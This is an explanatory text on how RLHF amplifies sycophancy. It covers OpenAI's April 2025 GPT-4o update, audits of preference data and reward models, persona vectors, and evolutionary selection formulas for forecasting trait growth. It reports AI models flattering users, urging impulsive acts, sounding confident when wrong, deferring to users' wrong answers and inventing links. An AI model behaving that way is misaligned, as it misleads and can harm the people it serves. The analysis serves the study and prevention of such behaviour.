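| Release | OpenAI staff | The best model overall | Whatever the most trusted evidence favours |

The last column lists suspicions to test, and OpenAI confirms only the one about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A full table would also need rows for the filters on pretraining text and for the choice among checkpoints, which OpenAI's account does not describe.

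### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025, and the new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of candour. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. OpenAI had not asked for any of this, and it explicitly discourages sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave.

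The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This was reasonable, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

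This can happen without anyone altering the primary signal itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores one point lower than a candid one on the primary signal and two points higher on thumbs. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall (−0.8 + 0.4). If developers shift the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher (−0.6 + 0.8). Training would then push the policy toward flattery, although the flattering answer still scores one point lower on the primary signal.

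The later checks did not stop the update. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy specifically. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its required pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. Staff had to choose between the favourable results and the testers' unease, and they decided to release the update.

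By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including those of personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline tests and user trials, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, wrote that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated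 tests and user trials over its testers.

The inventory suggests a more specific problem, which is that users' approval both shaped the model during training, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and served as evidence in the trial that was supposed to catch mistakes. An answer that pleased people in the moment could do well at both points. The testers were the only judges who were looking at the model's manner and were not ordinary users, so their unease deserved more weight than their numbers alone would justify.

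To the extent that thumbs ratings caused the flattery, this was unconscious selection in Darwin's sense, because users rewarded the answers they liked and nobody set out to make the model flatter them. How much the ratings contributed is uncertain. OpenAI wrote only that each change "may have played a part", and it published no comparison of versions trained with and without the new signal. It is also unclear how new the signal was, because OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback but described thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. OpenAI also didn't report whether users were rewarding the flattery or something that came with it, such as warmth.

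### Pairs that differ in one trait

Developers could have looked for this problem before training by comparing how often users gave a thumbs-up to flattering answers and to candid ones. This comparison is hard to interpret, though, because flattering answers may also be longer or more polite. A cleaner test uses two answers that differ only in the trait being tested.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran such a test for five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one trait, then rewrite the result to remove that trait. They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, because any rewriting also changes an answer in other ways. They used 100 questions for each trait, and three people judged each pair.

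They tested four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges. For each trait, they measured how often a model favoured the exaggerated version and how often it disagreed with the human majority. The two measures can differ widely. The models favoured list formatting 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, so the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. With vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. Across all five traits, the disagreement rate was 39.4%.

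The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people, who chose them about 50% of the time. The commercial language models chose them 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with a language model to save money may therefore start selecting for flattery when the raters had not, and the inventory should treat this as a change of selector.

To find the source of the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 comparisons from the data that all four reward models were trained on. When only one of two answers used a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a slight preference, yet the reward models' judgements of jargon differed greatly from those of humans. The reward models may have exaggerated a weak pattern in their data.

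To correct the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on added comparisons in which the losing answer had the unwanted trait. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of large improvements on vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy. With only 100 pairs per trait, the rise for sycophancy could be due to chance. The researchers attribute both rises to overcorrection, because the reward models had not originally favoured either trait more than people did. The test covered only single questions in English, and flattery may well build up over a long conversation.

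Overcorrection also appears in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models, four of them near the top of a public ranking. The models compared incorrect solutions to school maths problems with correct ones, which were either similar in length or padded from about 170 words to about 480. An old model picked the correct solution far more often when it was padded, which showed a preference for length. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove that preference, picked the correct solution less often when it was padded, because they penalised length enough to prefer some short wrong answers.

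The same study put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. All five reward models gave wrong answers higher scores without this hedge than with it, so training on those scores would reward a model for sounding certain when it is wrong. Fein and colleagues also tested messages in which the user suggested a wrong answer, using only questions on which the reward model had ranked the right answer first without the suggestion. With the suggestion, the reward models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

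This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that reward models favour flattery no more than people do, because the two studies measured different things. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested effusive agreement with the user's point of view, and Fein and colleagues tested whether a reward model gives up a correct answer. Both call it sycophancy, so an inventory entry that reads only "checked for sycophancy" could mean either.

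### Searching preference data for unnamed features

Paired answers can only test traits that somebody has thought of. Several methods instead search human comparisons for whatever distinguishes the winning answers from the losing ones.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, use a language model to guess at the raters' rules. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles and a model grades answers by them. The inverse method starts from the grades and recovers a list of principles in five steps:

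1. A language model sees a comparison and its outcome, and proposes rules that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software groups similar rules.
3. It keeps one rule from each group.
4. A language model applies each rule to the comparisons and predicts the winners.
5. The rules that predict best form the final list.

To look for biases, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate rules from 1,000 comparisons, picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested those on about 13,000 comparisons. In PRISM, a collection of conversations on contentious topics, "prefer the overly lengthy answer" applied to 97% of pairs and correctly predicted the choice in 58% of those. "Prefer the numbered list" applied to only 18% of pairs, but was right in 72% of those. For every 100 pairs, the length rule therefore makes about 15 more right predictions than wrong ones, and the list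 rule about 8. The length preference is weaker, but it matters more for training because it applies to far more pairs.

Raters in PRISM and in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, chose the vaguer answer only about a quarter of the time. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested often differed from human judgement on vagueness. The comparison is loose because the data came from different collections, but it is a good reason to audit the reward model as well as the ratings.

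Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that the method can find a rule that predicts the raters' choices but isn't the one the raters followed, and that several quite different lists may predict those choices equally well.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use statistics to find the features and call on a language model only to name them. They convert each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes its input in terms of a few features from a fixed list, then learns 32 features that capture how the answers differ. About four are active for any given pair. A language model reads the pairs where a feature is strongest and describes it, and the researchers drop any description that fails to predict the feature on new pairs.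 Finally they estimate how each feature affects the raters' choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bz* + *cℓ*))

Here *z* is the difference between the two answers on the feature, *ℓ* is the difference in word count and *a* is a constant. Including *ℓ* means that *b* measures the effect of the feature with length held fixed. Movva and colleagues analysed seven sets of comparisons, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the features they found in four of them:

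| Data | Feature of the response | Change in its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic, leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Reddit | Encouragement or anecdotes in place of guidance | +10 |

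The LMArena refusals were often correct responses to toxic requests, but they lost to answers that complied. To test whether this affected training, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the 1,000 comparisons where the feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the changed data. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and the model's other abilities did not get worse. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the comparisons and observed the effect on the reward model.

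The sustainability result shows that a feature can mislead when nobody reads the examples. Hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the low ratings, since three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The answers had brought up sustainability in response to unrelated questions. But a reward model trained on those ratings could learn to penalise any mention of the topic, even when it is relevant.

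Movva and colleagues found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI did, and the older method missed the LMArena refusals. But on average, their method's features achieve only about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing, so much of what drives the raters' choices remains unnamed. The method also can't detect a preference for a trait on which the two answers never differ. For example, if every answer in the data flatters the user, the votes can't show whether raters like flattery.

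*UNMASK* (2026) extends the search to structural cues, such as length thresholds and numbers of list items, that a search for particular words and phrases would miss. It rediscovered the known biases toward length and formatting without being told to look for them. On one set of comparisons, about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features was significant. The method could not determine whether the data had no such cues or only cues it could not describe. *RewardExplainer* (2026) applies the idea to a reward model's scores. From 50 pairs of responses, it found six suspicious patterns, including needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Further training against such patterns made three reward models less susceptible to superficial cues.

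None of these studies checked whether a language model trained on the data would pick up the features, but Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did so in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They analysed Dolci, a widely used public dataset, using features from inside the model they were about to train, an 8-billion-parameter Llama. They predicted which groups of features would become more common, trained the model directly on the comparisons, and counted the features in its answers before and after. For patterns across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the features changed (R² = 0.9). For patterns tied to particular kinds of prompt, the figure was 58%, partly because many of these patterns made up only about 0.1% of the data. The prompts came from Dolci itself, so these results are weak evidence of how the model would change on unfamiliar prompts.

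The search found some comparisons that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and after training it complied more often on standard safety tests. Other groups of comparisons taught it to go along with users' speculative physics, to supply links, almost all of them invented, for sensitive problems, and to recognise which benchmark a question came from.

The researchers could not always remove the patterns they found. They tried to suppress four of the narrower behaviours, and only the invented links fell by a statistically significant amount. For another of the four, fan fiction on questionable themes, they filtered out the relevant comparisons, but the model still tended to write more of it after training. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the data from the earlier fine-tuning stage. An overseer who had audited only the comparisons would have missed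 those examples, so the inventory needs a row for every stage.

### Directions that stand for character traits

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in the space of those numbers that corresponds to a character trait. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Software uses it to produce some responses that show the trait and some that don't, averages the activations for each group and subtracts:

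**v** = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

To screen training data, an overseer runs each response through the model and projects the model's activations **h** onto this direction to get the score **h** · **v** / |**v**|. If preferred responses score higher than rejected ones on the direction for sycophancy, training on them will probably make the model more sycophantic. Like paired answers, the screen covers only traits that somebody has named, but it can sort a large dataset quickly and identify the individual examples responsible.

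Bhalla and colleagues tested this kind of screen by planting traits such as cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence in the data. They rewrote the responses to 5% of the fine-tuning prompts, and the preferred responses in 5% of the comparisons, to show these traits. The trained models picked up the traits. The researchers then used the directions to find the tokens that expressed the traits and leave them out of training. This was less reliable for the broad traits than their other methods, such as subtracting the trait's score from the reward. Cheerfulness is spread through a whole response, so there may be no particular words to remove.

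A direction can also cover more than the trait it is named after. In a second experiment, Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress one kind of formatting at a time, such as bold type. Most of their methods also reduced emoji, tables and dashes, apparently because a detector trained on bold type had learned to detect ornate style in general. Fein and colleagues greatly reduced a reward model's biases about length and hedging by removing a single direction from its activations. They had a similar difficulty with sycophancy, because they could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without trade-offs such as less agreement with users who were right.

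Sometimes the data contain too little of a trait for screening to help. Apart from the physics examples, Bhalla and colleagues found few clearly sycophantic responses in the Dolci comparisons, yet the trained model was very sycophantic on standard tests. It had been nearly as sycophantic before training on the comparisons, so even a perfect screen would have left the problem in place.

For a trait like that, an overseer would have to look further back. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that these directions form early in pretraining, and that a direction taken from an early checkpoint can still strengthen its trait in the finished model. So an overseer can probably extract a direction from the base policy and keep using it after later stages. But *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes traits for which the standard method yields no usable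 direction, although the researchers recovered one from a related fine-tuned model. Bhalla and colleagues also found that a direction for refusal worked less well after they used it to steer the model during training.

### Checking a selector again after correcting it

A developer who finds a bias will usually correct the reward model and repeat the audit. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that the repeated audit can look perfect while training goes wrong. They trained a small Llama model against one of the reward models from Fein and colleagues' study, subtracting points for length, with four runs at each of three penalty strengths.

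| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length of responses | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Mean confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty worked as intended, and scores on a multiple-choice test did not change, but the model became more confident and less accurate. In the runs without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the base policy's level, so the penalty caused the change, not reinforcement learning alone. A likely explanation is that hedges add words and already lower reward model scores, so a model penalised for length drops them first.

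Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can rule this out, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response in the set. Their proof constructs four cases that have the same reward model, correction and audit data, and differ only in the base policy. Every audit score is the same in all four cases, but after training one policy has improved cleanly, one has improved but acquired another bias, one has exchanged one bias for another with no gain in quality, and one has become worse. The audit covers a fixed set of responses, whereas training moves the policy toward whatever high-scoring responses it can produce, which depend on the base policy.

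In a survey of 30 published corrections, none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had gone rather than moved. Twelve measured the resulting policy and found an improvement, but did not report enough about what else had changed.

As a remedy, they propose letting the corrected reward model select on a small scale before anyone relies on it. The simplest way is best-of-N sampling, in which the base policy writes, say, 64 responses to each prompt and the reward model picks one. The overseer then compares these picks with the uncorrected reward model's, for accuracy and for every trait on the watch list, though a bias that is not on the list can still grow unnoticed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two base policies of different origins, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

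## Predicting which unnamed traits will grow

An overseer who has listed the selectors can often calculate before training which unnamed traits those selectors will increase. The calculation needs a sample of the base policy's responses, along with each response's score and traits. Most of the mathematics comes from biologists and animal breeders, who developed it for populations of living things. It applies to training because a policy is a kind of population, in which every possible response has a share.

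### Price's equation and the breeder's equation

Suppose four self-fertilising plants are 20, 30, 40 and 50 cm tall and leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 offspring. A plant's relative fitness, *w*, is its number of offspring divided by the average number, which here is 1. If every offspring grew exactly as tall as its parent, the average height would rise from 35 cm to 42.5 cm.

This rise equals the covariance of *w* and height, *z*, written Cov(*w*, *z*). The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when high values of one tend to go with high values of the other. The average height of the offspring is the average of *wz*, because each parent counts once for every offspring it leaves. The average of *w* is always 1, so Cov(*w*, *z*) is the average of *wz* minus the average of *z*, which is the rise in average height.

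Offspring usually differ from their parents by some amount, Δ*z*. George Price, who had worked as a chemist and a science journalist before he turned to evolution, allowed for this in the equation that now bears his name:

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

E stands for the average over the parents. The first term is the effect of selection. The second, called transmission, covers everything else.

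Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, notes that the equation follows from definitions alone, so it can't be used by itself to predict anything. Critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to be told this, and that the equation likewise defines selection. People can use it to make forecasts once they can specify *w* in advance. Field biologists can rarely do this, but developers come close because they choose the reward.

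The geneticist Alan Robertson reached the covariance result at about the same time as Price, while working out how farm animals would respond to selection. The covariance of a trait with relative fitness is the selection differential, *S*, which is 7.5 cm for the plants. Breeders multiply it by the trait's heritability, *h*², which is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genes with additive effects. The product is the response to selection, *R*:

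*R* = *h*²*S*

This is the breeder's equation. If the heritability of height is 0.4, the offspring will average 38 cm, 3 cm more than the parents' generation. The other 4.5 cm of the tall plants' advantage came from good soil or light, which they could not pass on, and it appears in Price's equation as a transmission term of −4.5 cm.

A trait can have a real selection differential and still not change in the next generation. Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, studied 3,808 superb fairy-wren nestlings in and around Canberra's botanic gardens over 26 breeding seasons. About 40% of the young birds died in the four weeks after leaving the nest, and the heavier ones survived more often. The researchers looked for a genetic link between weight and survival, using a pedigree of up to 13 generations, and found none. Weight and survival did rise and fall together,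 both within and between years, so good conditions probably made chicks heavier and kept them alive. If so, the survival of heavier chicks would not make the next generation heavier, and earlier work on the same birds had found no change in average weight.

The breeder's equation holds only if the trait itself causes the difference in fitness, or if the analysis includes every correlated trait that does. Hajduk and colleagues point out that this condition is more plausible on a farm, where the breeder picks animals by the trait itself, than in the wild. Selection by human raters falls somewhere between the two, because something about an answer makes raters choose it, but usually nobody records what it was.

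### Direct and indirect selection

Until the 1980s, field biologists usually measured selection on one trait at a time, according to Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*. This left them unable to say whether a trait had changed because of its own effect on survival or because of a correlated trait's. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, showed how to separate the two with multiple regression. For two traits, the differential of the first is

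*s*₁ = *b*₁*P*₁₁ + *b*₂*P*₁₂

where *P*₁₁ is the variance of the first trait and *P*₁₂ is its covariance with the second. The selection gradient *b*₁ is the effect of the first trait on relative fitness with the second held fixed, so *b*₁*P*₁₁ is direct selection and *b*₂*P*₁₂ is indirect. Biologists can measure the differentials and the covariances, and then solve for the gradients. For any number of traits the solution is

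**b** = **P**⁻¹**s**

where **s** is the list of differentials and **P** is the table of variances and covariances.

One of Lande and Arnold's examples came from 94 bugs that Arnold collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 of them alive and 55 dead. Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, gives the results, measured here in standard deviations:

| Body part | Selection differential | Selection gradient |
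|---|---|---|
| Head | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Thorax | −0.06 | +0.58 |
| Scutellum (a plate on the back) | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| Wing | −0.43 | −0.74 |

The survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes than the average bug, yet a large thorax helped a bug to survive. This happened because bugs with large thoraxes also tended to have large wings (the correlation was 0.71), and large wings made survival less likely. The direct effect of the thorax contributed +0.58, the wings contributed −0.74 × 0.71, or about −0.53, and the other two parts contributed about −0.12. These add up to −0.07, which matches the differential apart from rounding. The gradients are imprecise because there were so few bugs, and the thorax gradient has a standard error of 0.19.

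The same thing can happen to a model. Developers could reward candour directly and still end up with a less candid model, if candid answers tended to have another property that reduced the reward by more than candour raised it.

### How training reweights the responses

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the covariance result for language models (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They start from the usual goal of this kind of training, which is to earn a high average reward without moving far from the base policy. If π₀(*y*) is the probability that the base policy gives response *y*, and π(*y*) is its probability after training, the policy should maximise

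average reward − (1/λ) × KL(π, π₀)

The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the trained policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. A larger λ reduces the penalty for moving away, so λ measures the selection pressure. The original paper writes β for it.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the total. It follows that *r*(*y*) − (1/λ) log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) must be the same for every response, since otherwise there would be something to gain by moving probability toward the response where it was higher. Rearranging gives

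π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) e^(λ*r*(*y*)) / *Z*

where *Z*, the base policy's average of e^(λ*r*), makes the probabilities add up to one. With λ = 1, a response that scores one point more than another gains on it by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

The ratio π(*y*)/π₀(*y*) is the response's relative fitness, because it compares the response's share after training with its share before. A response also keeps its traits, since a flattering sentence is just as flattering when the policy produces it more often. The transmission term in Price's equation is therefore zero, which leaves

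change in a trait = Cov(trait, e^(λ*r*)) / *Z*

Both averages are over the base policy's responses, so an overseer can estimate the change without training anything. When λ is small, e^(λ*r*) is close to 1 + λ*r* and the result simplifies to

change in a trait ≈ λ · Cov(trait, *r*)

In this form it is Robertson's result with reward in place of fitness. An overseer can rank the traits by how fast they will start to grow without knowing λ.

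An overseer has to calculate the covariance separately for each prompt and then average the results. If hard questions tend to get both low scores and hedged answers, hedging will correlate with low reward across all the responses, even if the raters are indifferent to it. The fairy-wren case is similar, with seasons in place of questions. This overall correlation doesn't affect training, because each response is compared only with other responses to the same prompt, but it will mislead an overseer who pools the data.

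For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the covariance is a simple product. If a share *p* of the responses have it,

Cov(trait, *r*) = *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is the trait's variance. It is zero if every response has the trait or if none does, so reweighting cannot amplify a trait that does not vary, however large the reward. Shapira and colleagues conclude that if a model is confident in an answer regardless of what the user believes, there is little sycophancy on that question for training to amplify.

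Rarity does much less to keep a trait from growing. Reweighting multiplies the odds of a trait by the average of e^(λ*r*) among the responses that have it, divided by the average among those that don't. Suppose a trait appears in 1% of responses and always adds one point to *r*. Its share rises to only 2.7% at λ = 1, but to 60% at λ = 5.

Best-of-*N* sampling follows a similar rule. Let *U*(*y*) be the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than *y*. The probability that *y* beats *N* − 1 rivals is *U*^(*N*−1), and any of the *N* draws could be the winner, so the relative fitness of *y* is *N* · *U*^(*N*−1) and

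change in a trait = *N* · Cov(trait, *U*^(*N*−1))

The formula is exact for best-of-*N* sampling, whereas the e^(λ*r*) formula describes an ideal that real training only approaches. The proof assumes that no two responses have the same score. If scores can tie, the overseer has to adjust *U* to match how the software breaks ties.

### A worked example

Suppose the base policy answers a question with these probabilities:

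| | Flattering | Not flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Incorrect | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Sixty percent of the responses are correct, 50% are flattering, and 40% are both. The two traits are therefore positively correlated, with a covariance of 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1. An automatic check scores correct responses 1 and incorrect ones 0, regardless of flattery.

Under best-of-2 with ties broken at random, at least one of the two responses is correct with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. Two thirds of correct responses are flattering, compared with a quarter of incorrect ones. The share of flattering picks is therefore 0.84 × 2/3 + 0.16 × 1/4 = 0.60, up from 0.50. Best-of-4 raises it to about 0.66.

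Under KL-regularised training at λ = 1, correct responses get a weight of e and incorrect ones a weight of 1. The total weight is 0.6e + 0.4 = 2.031. Flattering responses account for 0.4e + 0.1 = 1.187 of it, so their share rises to 0.585. The small-λ formula comes close, predicting a rise of 0.1, to 0.60.

None of this is direct selection. The covariances with reward are 0.24 for correctness and 0.1 for flattery, the variances are 0.24 and 0.25, and the covariance between the traits is 0.1. Solving **b** = **P**⁻¹**s**, with reward in place of relative fitness, gives *b* = 1 for correctness and

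*b* = (0.24 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.24) / (0.24 × 0.25 − 0.1²) = 0

for flattery. In Sober's terms, there is selection of flattery and selection for correctness.

Suppose instead that the raters like flattery, so the reward is correctness plus half a point for flattery. Suppose also that the two traits are independent in the base policy, with the same totals of 60% and 50%. At λ = 1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^0.5, or 1.65, and its share rises to 0.622. The gradient for flattery is now 0.5. An overseer who compared only the amount of flattery before and after training could hardly distinguish this case from the first.

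There are four combinations of base policy and reward, and in all of them flattery starts at 0.50:

| Base policy | Reward | Covariance of flattery with reward | *b* for flattery | Flattery at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traits correlated | Correctness | 0.100 | 0 | 0.585 |
| Traits independent | Correctness | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Traits correlated | Correctness + ½ flattery | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.699 |
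| Traits independent | Correctness + ½ flattery | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.622 |

If the reward depends only on correctness, making the traits independent removes the whole rise in flattery. If the raters also like flattery, it removes only the part of the rise that came from the correlation. Developers could use this difference in a retraining experiment to find out which kind of selection they have.

The example also bears on a proposal in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026), which models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide which of them receive computing power. If deceiving the evaluators adds to a system's success on top of its real ability, selection in the model increases both ability and deception, much as it increases both correctness and flattery when raters reward both. Harris suggests that allocating computing power by objective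 performance instead of human judgement may help. This would remove the direct reward for deception, but correctness in the example is already an objective criterion, and flattery still grows as long as the two are correlated. However large λ becomes, though, flattery cannot exceed two thirds, its share among the correct responses.

Developers might prefer to subtract something from the reward of every flattering response. Shapira and colleagues calculate the penalty that just stops a trait from growing:

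penalty = (1/λ) × log(average of e^(λ*r*) with the trait / average of e^(λ*r*) without it)

If the trait would not have grown without the penalty, the penalty is zero. They prove that, among all policies that have no more of the trait than the base policy, the penalised one is closest to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. In the first case above, the penalty is 0.34 points at λ = 1. It holds flattery at 0.50, but the share of correct responses rises to 0.78 instead of 0.80, because most flattering responses were correct.

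The researchers did not try the penalty in training. It also needs a reliable detector of the trait, and they warn that a policy trained against a detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. For instance, mild agreement with a user's opinion is hard to tell apart from neutrality.

### Rare responses and strong pressure

The small-λ formula fails badly when λ is large. At λ = 10, it predicts that flattery in the first case will rise by 100 percentage points, to 150% of responses, but the true figure is 67%. An overseer can avoid this error by using the exact formula. A worse problem is that the direction of the change can depend on λ.

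Suppose half of the responses are candid and always score 1, while the other half flatter. Most flattering responses score 0, but one in twenty is charming enough to score 3. Their average is only 0.15, so the small-λ formula correctly predicts that flattery will decline at first. At λ = 1, its share of responses has fallen from 50% to 42%. At λ = 2, its share is 74%, because a response that scores 3 has a weight of e⁶, or about 403, compared with about 7.4 for a candid one.

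Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which a few outstanding candid answers eventually reverse the growth of sycophancy, and they note that the reversal can happen in either direction. The dangerous direction for an overseer is when the trait shrinks in a cautious trial with light pressure but grows in the full training run.

The remedy is to compare the averages of e^(λ*r*) at the λ that developers will use, which requires enough responses to include rare ones. Repeating the calculation during training also helps. At any stage, a slight increase in λ changes a trait's average at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with reward among the current policy's responses, so an overseer who samples from a recent checkpoint can anticipate a reversal.

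### From raters' choices to the reward gap

The forecast depends on the difference in average reward between responses with a trait and responses without it. When the raters' choices fit the reward model's formula exactly, this difference equals the average *log-odds* that a response with the trait beats one without it. Log-odds give great weight to near-certain defeats, so how often raters prefer the trait can be a misleading guide to the difference.

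For example, suppose flattery is mild in nine cases out of ten and grotesque in the tenth. Flattering responses win 60% of comparisons when the flattery is mild and 1% when it is grotesque, which makes 54% overall. But the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model scores flattery slightly lower on average and light training will reduce it. Studies of preference data usually report win rates, and an overseer should convert them to log-odds before forecasting. Even the log-odds can give the wrong sign if the raters' choices don't fit the formula, as Shapira and colleagues show with an example of just four responses.

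They also suggest that raters might favour agreement because an agreeable answer feels more supportive, or because the rater shares the user's mistake. The second explanation implies that the bias should be strongest when people rate the answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT's users did with the thumbs buttons. The researchers present this as a conjecture and did not test it.

### Does the forecast work?

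Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer. One user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that the answer is probably yes. In other conversations the model has already answered, and the user objects and asks whether it is sure. The researchers generated 128 responses to each prompt, instructing the model to support the user's view in 64 and to be accurate and correct the user in the other 64. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

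The reward models gave agreement a higher average score than correction on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three models, so the larger ones were no safer, and it was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Correction scored higher on most prompts, so the models had no general preference for agreement.

The researchers next divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher, and took a different model as the base policy. They had it write *N* responses to each prompt, without instructions to agree or disagree, and let a reward model pick the best. As *N* grew, the share of sycophantic picks rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, so the forecast was right about the direction in both groups.

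Part of this success was guaranteed, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the responses. If the gap had been measured on the policy's own responses, the formulas would have largely fixed the result in advance. But the gap was measured on responses that a different model wrote to order, and it still predicted the direction of change in the policy's ordinary responses. This is useful because an overseer will often have to write examples of a trait that the base policy seldom shows. The experiment tested only the direction of the change, so it provides little evidence about whether the formulas predict the size correctly.

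The instructions may also have changed the style of the responses. A model told to support the user probably sounds warmer and more confident, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Some of the measured preference for agreement may therefore be a preference for warmth. This matters little for forecasting if agreement and warmth also occur together in the policy's responses, but it matters a great deal for choosing a remedy.

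There is less evidence from actual training. The researchers compared one fine-tuned Llama model with a version that had also gone through reinforcement learning, and the second was more sycophantic on the full set of prompts. This is a little surprising, because the reward models mostly favoured correction. The result is consistent with the theory, since a few prompts with large gaps can outweigh many with small ones, but a single pair of models cannot show that this is what happened.

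### Traits that nobody measured

The accuracy of a gradient depends on which traits the overseer records. If the overseer in the first case of the worked example had recorded only flattery and not correctness, the gradient for flattery would have been 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 instead of 0. The overseer would then have wrongly concluded that the raters or the automatic check favored flattery.

Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) explain that the covariance of a trait with fitness includes the effects of every correlated trait, measured or not, but cannot separate direct from indirect selection. Gradients can separate them, but only among the traits that somebody measured. An overseer should therefore use the covariance to predict whether flattery will grow, but needs gradients and a good list of traits to measure to find out why. Movva and colleagues' estimates of what raters prefer resemble gradients,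 but they hold only response length fixed, so a preference for some other correlated trait could account for part of any reported effect.

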